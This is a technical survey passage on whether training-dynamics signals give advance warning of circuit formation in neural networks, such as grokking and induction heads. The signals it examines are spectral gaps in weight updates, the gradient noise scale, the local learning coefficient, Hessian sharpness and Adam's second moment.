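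There is even less evidence on lead time. Xu cites a lead of 1,700 steps for one addition run, in which a gap between singular values of an attention weight matrix closed at step 1,400 and grokking followed at step 3,100. But that lead is based on the weights, not on recent updates. The published results for the updates compare a peak with the value at grokking and don't give the step at which an alarm would have gone off. On Dyck and SCAN, Xu describes the update spectrum as collapsing at the moment of grokking.

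The timing of related signals relative to grokking varied by task. In the addition run, one singular value of the attention weights separated from the others at step 2,800, about 300 steps before grokking. On Dyck and SCAN, the top two were still nearly equal at grokking and separated only afterwards. Xu also tracked the share of the weights' total movement since the start of training that lay along a single direction. On Dyck, this share peaked at step 600 and fell well before grokking, but on SCAN it kept rising while the network generalized.

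The meaning of a closing gap is also unclear. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, Xu argues that it destabilizes the weaker directions, so they rotate easily and the network can reorganize. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) uses a window of 20 updates and interprets the same decline as a sign that the top two directions are consolidating. These interpretations are hard to reconcile, because the second direction becomes harder to distinguish from the third as their strengths converge. In *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026) derive a related transition in the weight matrices rather than the updates, so their result isn't an independent replication.

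### Language models with 51 and 124 million parameters

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, applied the same measurement to language models. Xu trained the smaller model, which had 51 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Training ran for 10,000 steps with four random seeds, and Xu saved the weights every 200 steps, so ten updates covered 2,000 steps.

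With every seed, the ratio σ₂/σ₃ rose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while the model made most of its progress. It then levelled off before collapsing around step 7,500, give or take 300 steps. The validation loss flattened out at the same checkpoint or the next one, so the collapse provided at most 200 steps' warning that learning was slowing down. All four runs lasted 10,000 steps. In a companion experiment on the same architecture, Xu lowered the learning rate along a fixed curve over that period. If these runs used the same schedule, it could explain why the collapse came at nearly the same step each time.

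Whether the ratio led or followed the loss depended on the window length. With a window of 10 updates, the loss changed one checkpoint before the ratio. With 20 updates, the ratio led by one checkpoint, and with 25 it led by four, though the correlation at 25 was only 0.15. Xu attributes the reversal to longer windows integrating more of the training history, but a window that looks back over more history should react more slowly. The way the windows are dated may explain the reversal. The paper defines each window as starting at a given step and running forward, so a ratio dated to that step would include information from later steps. Xu also removed a smooth trend from both curves before comparing them. This requires data from the entire run, so a live monitor could not do it.

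Drift speed, the length of the average update, is a much simpler measurement than σ₂/σ₃ and did about as well. It correlated with the loss more strongly for two of the four seeds and less strongly for the other two.

The larger model was GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. At step 17,800, Xu switched its training data from one collection of web text to another. Three detection methods based on the ratio σ₃/σ₄ placed the switch at step 18,000 or 18,200, 200 to 400 steps late. The validation loss had already dropped from 3.29 to 3.16 by step 17,800. The switch was also an external change, and Xu did not test either model for the formation of a new circuit or ability, so these runs can't show whether the spectrum changes before one forms.

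Xu could tell which ratio to follow only afterwards, by comparing each one with the validation loss. σ₃/σ₄ matched the loss best, with a correlation of 0.87 and the loss leading by one checkpoint, while σ₂/σ₃, the ratio that had mattered in the smaller model, matched it worst, at 0.21. The correlation also changed sign during training, so a falling ratio could accompany either a falling or a rising loss. It was about −0.95 late in pretraining, between 0.7 and 0.9 after the switch, and negative again once the model began to overfit.

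Statistical tests of whether one curve helps predict the other also gave mixed results. With windows of 20 updates, the ratio helped predict the loss, and the reverse effect was not significant. With windows of 10 or 30, the stronger effect was from the loss to the ratio. Xu warns that about 50 checkpoints are too few for much confidence, and writes that at this scale the signal has no practical advantage over measuring the validation loss. According to Xu, the signal would be especially useful in settings like grokking, where the training loss does not signal the coming change.

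The method could run on much larger models because it doesn't need to store full updates. Xu projects each update onto about 100 random directions, which roughly preserves lengths and angles. In GPT-2, this changed the ratio by 5.7% on average. The ratio itself averaged only 1.08 and peaked at 1.13, so the error was nearly as large as the signal. With 500 directions, the error fell to 3.1%. Even a 5.7% error would be small for the 51-million-parameter model, where the ratio reached about 1.8.

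### How the optimizer changes the signal

Adam rescales every parameter's step, so it also influences which directions dominate the updates. Xu (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, studied this in the 51-million-parameter architecture, adding a small task that required the model to recall a value paired with a codeword. Between 78% and 81% of each layer's squared displacement from its starting weights lay along one direction, which Xu calls the backbone. Gradients from single batches were almost orthogonal to it (cosine about 0.0004), but updates accumulated over 200 steps had cosines with it between about 0.15 and 0.34 for most of early training. Xu concludes that the optimizer creates the backbone by accumulating gradients.

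Neither number is strong evidence on its own. In a long random walk through many dimensions, the same analysis would find 8/π², or about 81%, of the squared displacement along one direction. The comparison with single gradients is also uneven, because the total displacement is the sum of 50 of the 200-step updates. Even if those 50 updates were equally long and mutually perpendicular, each would have a cosine of about 0.14 with their sum.

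Changing the optimizer gives more direct evidence. Xu varied β₂ and measured the backbone's share of the movement, this time giving every checkpoint equal weight:

| β₂ | Share along the backbone | Total displacement | Best accuracy on the codeword task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 68.1% | 106 | 95% |
| 0.95 | 68.4% | 108 | 94% |
| 0.90 | 66.3% | 113 | 81% |
| 0.80 | 63.4% | 128 | 68% |
| 0 | 51.6% | 211,694 | 0.5% |

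The share hardly changed between β₂ = 0.95 and 0.99. It fell substantially only at β₂ = 0, where Adam's second moment reflects only the latest gradient. But that run never learned the codeword task and moved about 2,000 times as far as the others, so the failed training may explain its different geometry. The sweep also measures movement since the start of training, so it doesn't show how β₂ would affect the gaps among the last ten updates.

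Replacing AdamW with plain gradient descent had a larger effect. The weights then moved almost in a straight line, with or without momentum, even when Xu compared the models at the same validation loss. A monitor that tracked changes between the second and third directions would have very little to measure.

Xu also ran a preliminary comparison with Muon, an optimizer that evens out the strength of each update across the directions of a weight matrix. On the 51-million-parameter model, the largest gap came after the first direction under Muon and after the second under AdamW. The ratio at the gap was about 3 to 5 under Muon and 10 to 30 under AdamW, although both models reached a validation loss of about 1.2. Muon's learning rate was five times as high, so the optimizer may not account for the whole difference. Either way, neither the threshold nor the gap chosen for AdamW would carry over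 to the Muon run.

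## The gradient noise scale in language model pretraining

The gradient noise scale compares the variation in gradients across training examples with the length of the average gradient. Researchers have measured it in language models of up to 7 billion parameters, far larger than the models in which Xu studied recent updates. Like Xu's signal, though, it may add little warning beyond the loss curve, because in well-tuned runs it depends mainly on the loss and the learning rate.

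### Derivation from the loss

Let G be the gradient averaged over all the training data, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the gradients of single examples. The trace tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of the gradient's components. A minibatch of B examples estimates G with total variance tr(Σ)/B.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, asked how far one step along such an estimate can lower the loss. They expanded the loss to second order and averaged over all the batches that could have been drawn. With learning rate η and Hessian H, this gives

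```
expected change in loss ≈ −η·|G|² + ½η²·( GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B )
```

The first term is the progress from moving downhill. The other two are the penalties for curvature along the true gradient and for noise. With the best choice of η, the loss falls by

```
best decrease = (decrease without noise) / (1 + B_noise/B)
where B_noise = tr(HΣ) / GᵀHG
```

Computing B_noise requires the Hessian. If the curvature is the same in every direction, however, H is a multiple of the identity matrix and cancels out, leaving the simple form that almost everyone uses:

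```
gradient noise scale = tr(Σ) / |G|²
```

When the batch size equals the noise scale, each step makes half the progress it would make without noise. If the noise scale is 512, a step makes 1/9 of that noise-free progress with a batch of 64, 1/2 with a batch of 512 and 8/9 with a batch of 4,096. Increasing the batch from 64 to 512 therefore multiplies the progress per step by 4.5, but increasing it from 512 to 4,096 multiplies it by only about 1.8.

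### Measurement from two batch sizes

The squared length of a minibatch gradient g is on average |G|² + tr(Σ)/B. Measuring it at two batch sizes gives two equations, with the solution

```
|G|²  = (B_big·|g_big|² − B_small·|g_small|²) / (B_big − B_small)
tr(Σ) = (|g_small|² − |g_big|²) / (1/B_small − 1/B_big)
```

Suppose batches of 64 and 512 have squared gradient norms of 9 and 2. Then |G|² = (1,024 − 576)/448 = 1 and tr(Σ) = 7/(7/512) = 512, so the noise scale is 512.

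Large training runs often produce gradients at both batch sizes anyway, because each device computes a gradient on its share of the batch, and the devices then average these gradients.

The estimate is very noisy because |G|² is a small difference between two large numbers. If the first norm in the example were 9.9 instead of 9, the noise scale would be 663, so a 10% error in the norm would become a 30% error in the noise scale. Merrill, Arora and colleagues found in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) that some single estimates of |G|² are negative. To reduce this noise, McCandlish and colleagues average |G|² and tr(Σ) separately over many steps before dividing, which would delay any warning. Gray, Tiwari and colleagues showed in *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) that estimates are most precise when the small batch is a single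 example.

Adam's state contains a rough version of the same measurement. If G changes slowly, the second moments sum to about |G|² + tr(Σ)/B across all parameters. The squared first moments sum to about |G|² + tr(Σ)/(19B) at β₁ = 0.9, because averaging over steps cancels most of the noise. In the example, with a batch of 512, the two sums would be 2 and about 1.05, and solving for |G|² and tr(Σ) again gives 1 and 512. But McCandlish and colleagues saw gradients oscillate rapidly even under Adam, so the assumption that G changes slowly is doubtful.

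### The critical batch size

McCandlish and colleagues wanted a way to choose the batch size without a long search. They define the critical batch size as the batch size at which training needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. Across image classifiers, language models and game-playing agents, it ranged from tens of examples to millions, and the noise scale predicted it to within about a factor of ten. In an LSTM language model, an older type of network, the noise scale was about 1,000 tokens early in training and averaged 150,000 over the run. The critical batch size was 700 tokens early in training and averaged 100,000.

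Gray and colleagues note that OpenAI used the noise scale to guide batch sizes for GPT-3. In their own test on a model with 111 million parameters, they cut training time by 18% by increasing the batch size roughly in line with the noise scale.

Merrill and colleagues question two of the assumptions behind this use. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but language models are trained with Adam. The simple form of the noise scale also assumes equal curvature in every direction.

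The second assumption can matter a great deal. For example, if two directions have curvatures of 100 and 1, gradient components of 0.1 and 1, and a variance of 1 each, the simple noise scale is 2/1.01, or about 2. The full version is 101/2, or about 50, because most of the harm from noise comes from the sharper direction. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) found a similar concentration in sharp directions in language model pretraining. Raising the batch size 16-fold partway through a run left the loss higher than small-batch training would have. Keeping the small-batch updates in only the sharpest 0.001% of directions removed up to 59.5% of that gap, while keeping them in an equal number of random directions barely helped.

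Merrill and colleagues propose measuring the critical batch size directly, by branched training. They continue training several copies of a checkpoint, each with a different batch size. When they multiply the batch size by k, they multiply the learning rate by √k. After 2 billion tokens, they compare the smoothed losses. The critical batch size is the largest one whose loss is within 0.01 of the loss at every smaller batch size.

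They applied this to OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. In both, the critical batch size started near zero, grew quickly and then levelled off around 4,096 documents, or about 17 million tokens. In the smaller model it reached 2,048 documents by 168 billion tokens of training and 4,096 by 503 billion. A new 1-billion-parameter run that doubled its batch size at those two points reached a slightly lower loss than a small-batch run, with 43% fewer steps.

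The simple noise scale was several orders of magnitude below these measurements. A monitor could still work despite this gap, since the timing of its signal matters more than the absolute value. The more serious problem is that the noise scale in the 7-billion-parameter model did not follow the same trend as the measurements over training.

Branched training assumes the square-root rule for scaling the learning rate with batch size. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, report that the rule needed a small correction in their tuning runs. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) found no benefit from raising the learning rate as the batch grew. A different rule might change the measured values, though probably not by orders of magnitude.

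### Learning rate, loss and model size

*OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest public collection of noise scale measurements. It covers 433 training configurations: 178 for language models, 180 for image classifiers and 75 for diffusion models that generate images. The language models have between 22 million and 1 billion parameters, and each trained on 20 billion tokens of web text. The configurations vary the batch size and learning rate over a wide grid.

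With the same language model and batch size, raising the learning rate by factors of 8 and 16 changed the noise scale by nearly an order of magnitude. McCandlish and colleagues had explained this effect by comparing training to a physical system with a temperature, roughly the learning rate divided by the batch size. At a high temperature, the weights fluctuate higher up the walls of a valley in the loss surface, where the average gradient is large relative to the noise. When they cut the temperature 16-fold mid-run, by changing either the learning rate or the batch size, the noise scale rose about 16-fold, and it fell back once they restored the original settings. Gray and colleagues repeated the experiment on their transformer and found the predicted effect only for the learning rate.

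When Aach and colleagues paired each batch size with its best learning rate, the noise scale followed similar curves across a 16-fold range of batch sizes. Models of different sizes also had roughly the same noise scale at the same training loss. Larger models ended with higher values mainly because they reached lower losses. McCandlish and colleagues had reported the same pattern in LSTMs of three sizes.

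Aach and colleagues also found that the noise scale underestimated the critical batch size of language models, but by much less than in the OLMo measurements. The two groups define the critical batch size differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

### Why the loss curve may be enough

These regularities make the noise scale useful for planning a run but less useful as a warning signal. If it is a function of the loss at a given temperature, an alarm set at a noise scale of 500,000 tokens is equivalent to an alarm set at some value of the loss, which is much less noisy.

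The noise scale also changes for reasons unrelated to a new circuit. The language models in OpenGNS finish training at a tenth of their peak learning rate, which by the temperature argument could raise the noise scale up to tenfold. Some large runs also change the batch size. One schedule in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* increases it from 2 million to 6 million tokens.

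Gradient noise can rise just because the weights move away from their starting values, even without training. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) took untrained OLMo2 models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters and moved their weights in random directions. The noise grew with distance from the starting weights. So a gradual rise in noise during training is weak evidence that a network is reorganizing.

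However, the runs agree only approximately, and the agreement is between curves that span a whole run and several orders of magnitude. A real 20% dip lasting 200 steps could be invisible on such a plot. A monitor could look for these dips by using earlier runs to predict the noise scale from the current loss, learning rate and batch size. It would then track the difference between the measured and predicted values, since only that difference could provide information that the loss curve doesn't.

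The argument is also weaker for grokking, where the training loss is near its floor long before the network generalizes. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) reports that, 100 to 200 epochs in advance, a different gradient statistic separated runs that grokked from runs that did not. The statistic was a dimension calculated from cascades in the gradients, and the networks were small and learned modular addition or XOR. The result suggests that gradients can contain information that the training loss lacks, but the noise scale might not capture it.

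### Separate components and separate layers

Tracking |G|² and tr(Σ) separately might reveal more than their ratio. If both double, the noise scale stays the same even though the gradients have changed. This could happen if a forming circuit gave some examples much larger gradients than others. The ordinary gradient norm would also rise, so the separate components would have to be more informative than a measurement that nearly every training run already logs. They would be most useful when they move in opposite directions, because the norm can then stay the same. In the earlier example, with a batch of 512, the squared norm of 2 could come from |G|² = 1 and tr(Σ) = 512, or from |G|² = 1.5 and tr(Σ) = 256. The noise scale is 512 in the first case and about 171 in the second.

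Another option is to measure each layer separately, since an average over the whole network can hide a small circuit's contribution. The output layer may dominate that average. *Memory-Efficient LLM Pretraining via Minimalist Optimizer Design* (2025) found that the last layer had far more gradient variance than any other in two types of language model.

The evidence on whether layers carry separate information is mixed. Gray and colleagues grouped layers by type and found that the groups' noise scales closely tracked one another. The noise scale of the normalization layers alone predicted the total, which was about 1.4 times as large. But each group pools layers from every depth. *Noise-Adaptive Layerwise Learning Rates* (2025) measured individual layers of a LLaMA model halfway through training and found large differences within groups. Among the layers that produce attention queries and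 keys, the noise ranged from 0.003 to 0.026. Measurements from a single point in training don't show whether the noise also changes at different times in different layers.

How much the measurement slows training depends on the method. Gray and colleagues can measure normalization layers with almost no slowdown. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, measuring every layer example by example reduced training from 57% to 40% of the hardware's peak speed. Comparing norms across devices would slow training much less, because the software only has to keep each layer's norm instead of adding the norms together, but the estimates would be noisier.

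### How to test it against a known event

No published study appears to have compared the noise scale with the formation of a known circuit. OpenGNS does allow a first test of the noise scale against instability, a different kind of event, because Aach and colleagues kept the runs that diverged, with measurements up to the point of failure. Twelve language models diverged through loss spikes, and nine diffusion models also failed.

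A researcher could choose an alarm rule on some of these configurations and count its misses and false alarms on the rest. All twelve language models were among the roughly 60 language runs that used one of the two highest learning rates. A rule that flagged all of those runs would therefore catch all twelve, with nearly 50 false alarms. The noise scale would have to do better than that rule, and better than the loss and |G|² alone. The dataset doesn't include optimizer state, so it can't show how the noise scale compares with Adam's second moment.

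Testing for a circuit is harder because the dataset contains measurements but no saved weights, so nobody can look inside the models to see when a circuit formed. For induction heads, a formula could supply an approximate date. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of steps before these heads appear depends on the batch size and the sequence length, but not noticeably on the size of the model:

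```
steps ≈ e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)
```

B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in a sequence. For a batch of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, the formula gives about 780 steps, or 0.4 billion tokens. The correlation between the predictions and the observed timing was 0.986.

If the OpenGNS language models used sequences of that length, the formula predicts that induction heads form within the first billion tokens at every batch size in the grid. The learning rate was still rising during that period, so the noise scale would have been changing even if no induction heads had formed. Each configuration also has only one random seed.

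A better test would retrain the smallest model, with 22 million parameters, from several seeds. The learning rate would reach its full value well before the predicted step and then stay constant. Frequent checkpoints would show when induction heads formed in each run. To pass, the noise scale would have to predict which seeds formed them early and which late. The formula can't do this because it predicts the same step for every seed. The training loss might be able to, since Olsson and colleagues saw a bump in it while induction heads formed. To count false alarms, the experiment would also need models that never form these heads. Aoyama and colleagues found that training on sequences of 16 tokens or fewer prevents them from forming, but shorter sequences would also change the gradient noise.

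## Curvature while small language models form induction heads

One research group has measured the shape of the loss surface while induction heads formed in a language model with 3 million parameters. Their measure, the local learning coefficient, began to fall about 2,000 steps before the induction heads formed. The previous-token heads, which are the first half of the circuit, were already strengthening by then, so someone who knew to track them could have predicted the change without the coefficient. There is no comparable result for sharpness or other standard measures of curvature.

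### Dating the circuit

Induction heads suit this test because researchers know what they do and can date their formation closely. Olsson and colleagues saved their small models every 50 steps and saw the phase change between about 1 and 3 billion training tokens. When they removed the induction heads from small models, the models benefited much less from context. They also let each attention head look up a token by a blend of that token and the one before it, which does the previous-token head's job within a single layer. With this change, one-layer models went through the phase change too, and deeper models went through it earlier than usual.

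Aoyama and colleagues identify induction heads by running the model on repeated sequences of random tokens, so memorized phrases can't help. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). They calculate a prefix-matching score by repeating a sequence of 50 random tokens and averaging the head's attention to the correct earlier token. A head that always gave that token 80% of its attention would score 0.8. A previous-token score averages the head's attention to the token immediately before the current one.

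In the models that Aoyama and colleagues trained, the prefix-matching score jumped shortly before the model could copy reliably, so the score is already an early warning. Curvature would have to improve on both the score and their formula, which predicts the timing from the batch size and sequence length. They trained six configurations from three random seeds each and found that timing varied little between seeds, so there is little left for another signal to predict once the settings are known.

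In Olsson and colleagues' small models, the learning rate rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the phase change. Sharpness responds strongly to the learning rate, so a bend in its curve during this period could come from the schedule. Standard one-layer models trained on the same schedule would be a natural control, since they can't form induction heads.

### What the Hessian can miss

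Sharpness is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, and the trace is the sum of all its eigenvalues. Both can be estimated without computing the full Hessian, which would have 9 trillion entries for a model with 3 million parameters. Power iteration finds the sharpness by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian until the vector points along the sharpest direction. Hutchinson's estimator estimates the trace by averaging zᵀHz over many random vectors z whose entries are each 1 or −1. If H is [[3, 1], [1, 2]], the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) give 7 and 3, and their average is the trace, 5. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) applies both methods to language models, but only at each model's best checkpoint, so it doesn't show how curvature changes during training.

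Fisher information measures how strongly a network's predictions respond to small changes in its parameters. It is an average of squared gradients, calculated with labels drawn from the network's own predictions instead of the data. If those predictions match the data, it equals the Hessian. (Spectral heat capacity, another signal that researchers have tried on induction heads, is based on how the losses of different examples fluctuate together.)

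The local learning coefficient, or LLC, measures how quickly the region of low loss around a solution shrinks as the definition of "low" becomes stricter. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε

```
V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ
```

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the LLC. With a single weight x and a minimum at zero, it works out as follows:

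| Loss | Second derivative at 0 | Width of the region with loss below ε | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 2 | 2·ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| 100x² | 200 | 0.2·ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| x⁴ | 0 | 2·ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| 0 (flat) | 0 | unlimited | 0 |

The Hessian can't distinguish x⁴ from a flat direction, because both have a second derivative of zero at the minimum. But changing the weight changes the loss under x⁴ and has no effect in a flat direction. The LLC distinguishes these two cases, though it can't distinguish x² from 100x², as the Hessian can. The contributions of independent directions add up, so a network's LLC works as a count of the directions that affect the loss, with flatter directions counting for less. Networks that make fuller use of their weights should have a higher LLC.

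Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimate the LLC by sampling. Starting from the current weights w*, a sampler takes small, noisy gradient steps and records the loss:

```
LLC estimate = nβ · (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)
```

The constant nβ sets how strongly the sampler is biased toward low loss. If the loss is x², the samples have an average loss of 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2. For x⁴, the average loss is 1/(4nβ) and the estimate is 1/4. Multiplying either loss by 100 does not change its estimate.

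In practice, the sampler also needs a pull back towards w*, or it would wander off to better solutions. The pull has a strength γ, and it brings curvature back into the estimate. A quadratic direction with curvature h then contributes

```
½ · h / (h + γ/(nβ))
```

instead of ½. Hoogland and colleagues give settings for their language model that put γ/(nβ) at about 4.6. A direction with a curvature of 46 would contribute 0.45, but one with a curvature of 0.46 would contribute only 0.05. The estimate is therefore partly a measure of curvature after all. The theory also defines the LLC only at a minimum, whereas Hoogland and colleagues apply the estimator throughout training. They report that it stays stable if the pull is strong enough, but they have no theoretical explanation for this.

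### Five stages in a small language model

Their main model had two attention layers with no other layers between them, the simplest standard transformer that can form induction heads. They trained it on part of the Pile, a large collection of text, and estimated the LLC at checkpoints. After the run, they smoothed the LLC curve and placed a boundary wherever it levelled off, which divided training into five stages.

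| Stage | Steps | LLC | Main change in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | Rises | Learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | Rises | Starts to use token positions and learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Falls | Previous-token heads strengthen |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Rises | Induction heads form and the gain from context appears |
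| LM5 | From 17,000 | Noisy | No major change found |

The first boundary, at step 900, coincides with a change in the model's behaviour. Its predictions came closest to simple two-token statistics at about that time, and the position embeddings began to affect its predictions immediately afterwards.

The boundary at step 6,500 is the best candidate for a warning, because the LLC peaked there and then fell for 2,000 steps before two second-layer heads began to score well on prefix matching. But the first signs of the circuit that produces these induction heads appeared at about the same time as the peak, or slightly before it. During LM2, some first-layer heads already attended more to the previous token, and the heads that later formed the circuit had started to read from and write to the same directions. The previous-token scores of the circuit's two first-layer heads then rose through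 LM3 and LM4.

The LLC began to rise again at step 8,500, as the induction heads formed, so this boundary was not an early warning of their formation. The last boundary, at step 17,000, marks the end of the change.

A live monitor would get less than 2,000 steps' warning from the peak, because it could recognize the peak only after the curve had clearly begun to fall. The smoothing also used later checkpoints, which a live monitor would not have. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries depend on the amount of smoothing, the spacing of checkpoints and the threshold for calling the curve flat. They did not set an alarm rule in advance or count false alarms.

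The experimenters repeated the run with different seeds and found the first four stages in all five. In three of the five, the last stage split into further stages. No known change accompanied these extra boundaries, so they might be false alarms, noise, or signs of an unmeasured change. The detailed circuit scores come from the main run, so it isn't clear whether seeds with an earlier LLC peak also formed induction heads earlier.

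The LLC takes much more compute than the scores it would have to outperform. Each estimate in the main run used 20 samplers with 200 steps each, or 4,000 minibatch gradients per checkpoint. Analysing the whole run took about 200 GPU hours. Analysing the other runs with fewer samplers took about 2 hours each on Google's TPU chips, and the main stages still appeared. The previous-token score needs only forward passes on short synthetic sequences.

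The LLC's advantage is that developers can track it without knowing in advance which circuit will form. An unexpected dip could prompt them to look inside the model, but it would not show them where to look. Hoogland and colleagues expect the LLC to reveal only large changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning. A narrow ability that involved few weights might not change the whole network's LLC.

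### How Hessian statistics compared

Hoogland and colleagues compared the LLC with the Hessian in a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that learned linear regression, not in the language model. Each input contained example points from a new linear function, and the model had to predict the next value. Its LLC curve also divided training into five stages, with boundaries at steps 1,000, 40,000, 126,000 and 320,000. During the second stage, the model learned to use the examples. In the third and fourth, it became less reliable on unusually large inputs while many of its normalization weights shrank to zero.

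The Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues at first rose with the LLC. At about step 20,000 they began to fall while the LLC kept rising, and at about step 120,000 they began to rise again. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the Hessian revealed only one of the four boundaries, presumably the one at step 126,000.

This comparison favours the LLC because the LLC curve defined the boundaries, so any signal that behaved differently was bound to miss some of them. The Hessian's turn at step 20,000 came in the middle of the stage in which the model learned to use its examples, and it may reflect a real change that the LLC did not show. A fairer comparison would date the changes from the model's behaviour or its weights, then measure how far in advance each signal moved. The loss would be a strong candidate in that comparison, since by the experimenters' account two of the four boundaries were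 clearly visible in it, one more than in the Hessian.

The evidence on Fisher information is similar. According to Hoogland and colleagues, *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Angelica Chen and others, 2024) found that it spiked when a language model's attention heads began to follow the grammatical structure of sentences. The spike coincided with the change, so it is not evidence of advance warning.

### Adam's second moment as a curvature estimate

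If Fisher information were useful, Adam might already store an estimate of it. Kingma and Ba described Adam's v as an approximation to the Fisher diagonal, the part of the Fisher information that considers each parameter separately. *Fishers for Free* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) examined how good the approximation is. Both v and the Fisher diagonal average squared gradients, but they differ in three ways that matter for monitoring.

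One difference between v and the curvature comes from the labels. Suppose a parameter directly sets the difference between the logits of two possible tokens, and the network gives the correct one a probability of p. With labels from the data, the squared gradient is (1 − p)². With labels sampled from the network's predictions, the average squared gradient is p(1 − p), which is also the exact curvature here. If a new induction head raised p from 0.1 to 0.9, the squared gradient would drop from 0.81 to 0.01, while the curvature would be 0.09 before and after. In this case, the drop in v would reflect the fall in the loss, which the loss curve already shows. Li and colleagues mostly calculate the Fisher diagonal with labels from the data, as many applications do, so their experiments don't test this difference.

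Adam also averages the gradients over a batch before squaring them, whereas the Fisher diagonal squares each example's gradient first. In Li and colleagues' derivation, multiplying v by the batch size corrects for this if sampling noise dominates. For a parameter with a mean gradient of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 across examples, the average squared gradient is 1.01. Batches of 10 give a corrected v of 1.1, but batches of 512 give 6.1. The estimate is far too high once the batch is much larger than the gradient noise scale, which is 100 in this example. In the one application where the scale of v mattered, Li and colleagues instead multiplied it by the number of examples used to compute the original Fisher diagonal. They had no theoretical justification for this factor, but it worked best.

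Finally, v includes gradients computed at earlier weights. At β₂ = 0.999, it averages over about the last 1,000 steps, or half the length of the LM3 stage. Lowering β₂ makes v respond faster but makes the estimate noisier.

Despite these differences, v worked well as a measure of which parameters matter most. Li and colleagues tried it in six settings, including merging fine-tuned models, pruning unneeded weights and protecting old skills while a network learned new ones. In most settings, v performed about as well as the Fisher diagonal, and it always beat methods that used neither. In one merging experiment, the Fisher diagonal took about eight hours to compute, while loading v took less than a tenth of a second.

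Some of their results are less encouraging for a monitor. On a series of image classification tasks, accuracy was 76.0% with the Fisher diagonal and 75.3% with v, but only 72.8% when they lowered β₂ to 0.95, a common value for large language models. Merging with v could also work less well when the fine-tuned models had not finished training, and a monitor would have to work during training. Most of the applications depend only on the relative sizes of v at the end of a run. A warning would have to come from changes in v over time, which Li and colleagues did not study.

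### Why sharpness stays near its limit

A more basic problem with using sharpness as a warning signal is that, in full-batch training, it hovers at the optimizer's stability limit, a regime known as the edge of stability. For Adam's preconditioned sharpness, that limit is 38/η at β₁ = 0.9. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues found that eight adaptive optimizers behave this way, each near its own limit, and saw similar effects in minibatch training, especially with large batches.

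An alarm that triggers when the sharpness is close to its limit would therefore stay on for most of training, whether or not a circuit was forming. Dividing the sharpness by its limit doesn't help, since the ratio stays near 1. The other eigenvalues might still carry information, because stability only requires them to stay below the limit. This is one reason to expect measures that cover many directions, such as the trace or the LLC, to be more informative.

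When the learning rate changes, the limit changes too, and sharpness tends to follow it. Kalra and colleagues trained GPT-style transformers with a learning rate that rose, stayed constant and then fell. The preconditioned sharpness fell during warm-up, levelled off at the limit and rose again at the end. If the learning rate rises from 0.0001 to 0.0004 during warm-up, the limit falls from 380,000 to 95,000. Any effect of a new circuit would have to be detectable on top of this fourfold change. By Kalra and colleagues' formula, a weight decay strength of 0.1 would also lower the limit, but only by 1.9.

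### Measurements on larger language models

In *Taming Curvature*, Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026) tracked the preconditioned sharpness of language models with up to 3 billion parameters. They estimated it by power iteration, starting from the sharpest direction at the previous training step rather than the standard random vector. That direction usually moves by less than 0.1 radians per step, at least in a four-layer model small enough for an exact calculation. Five multiplications by the Hessian from this starting point gave a more accurate estimate than 20 or more from a random vector.

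Even so, five multiplications take about as much compute as ten backward passes, whereas an ordinary training step needs one forward and one backward pass. Measuring at every step would make training several times slower. Measuring less often would save compute, but the direction would change more between measurements, so the saved vector would be a worse starting point.

Ramasinghe and colleagues trained models with 8, 16 and 32 layers at a peak learning rate of 0.008, 20 times the value they use for a standard, well-tuned run. In the two deeper models, sharpness surged during warm-up and training diverged. In the 8-layer model, which had 640 million parameters, curvature stayed low and training was stable. They report that the surges coincided with the instabilities but give no lead times.

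Ramasinghe and colleagues did not look for induction heads, but these runs also give indirect evidence about whether curvature surges when the heads form. Each batch had 1,024 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for which Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts induction heads at about step 600. That falls within the 2,000-step warm-up, so a surge in curvature in the deeper models could easily have been mistaken for a sign of induction heads. But the stable 8-layer model should have formed them too, as every standard model with more than one layer did in Olsson and colleagues' experiments. If it did, they formed without a surge in curvature.

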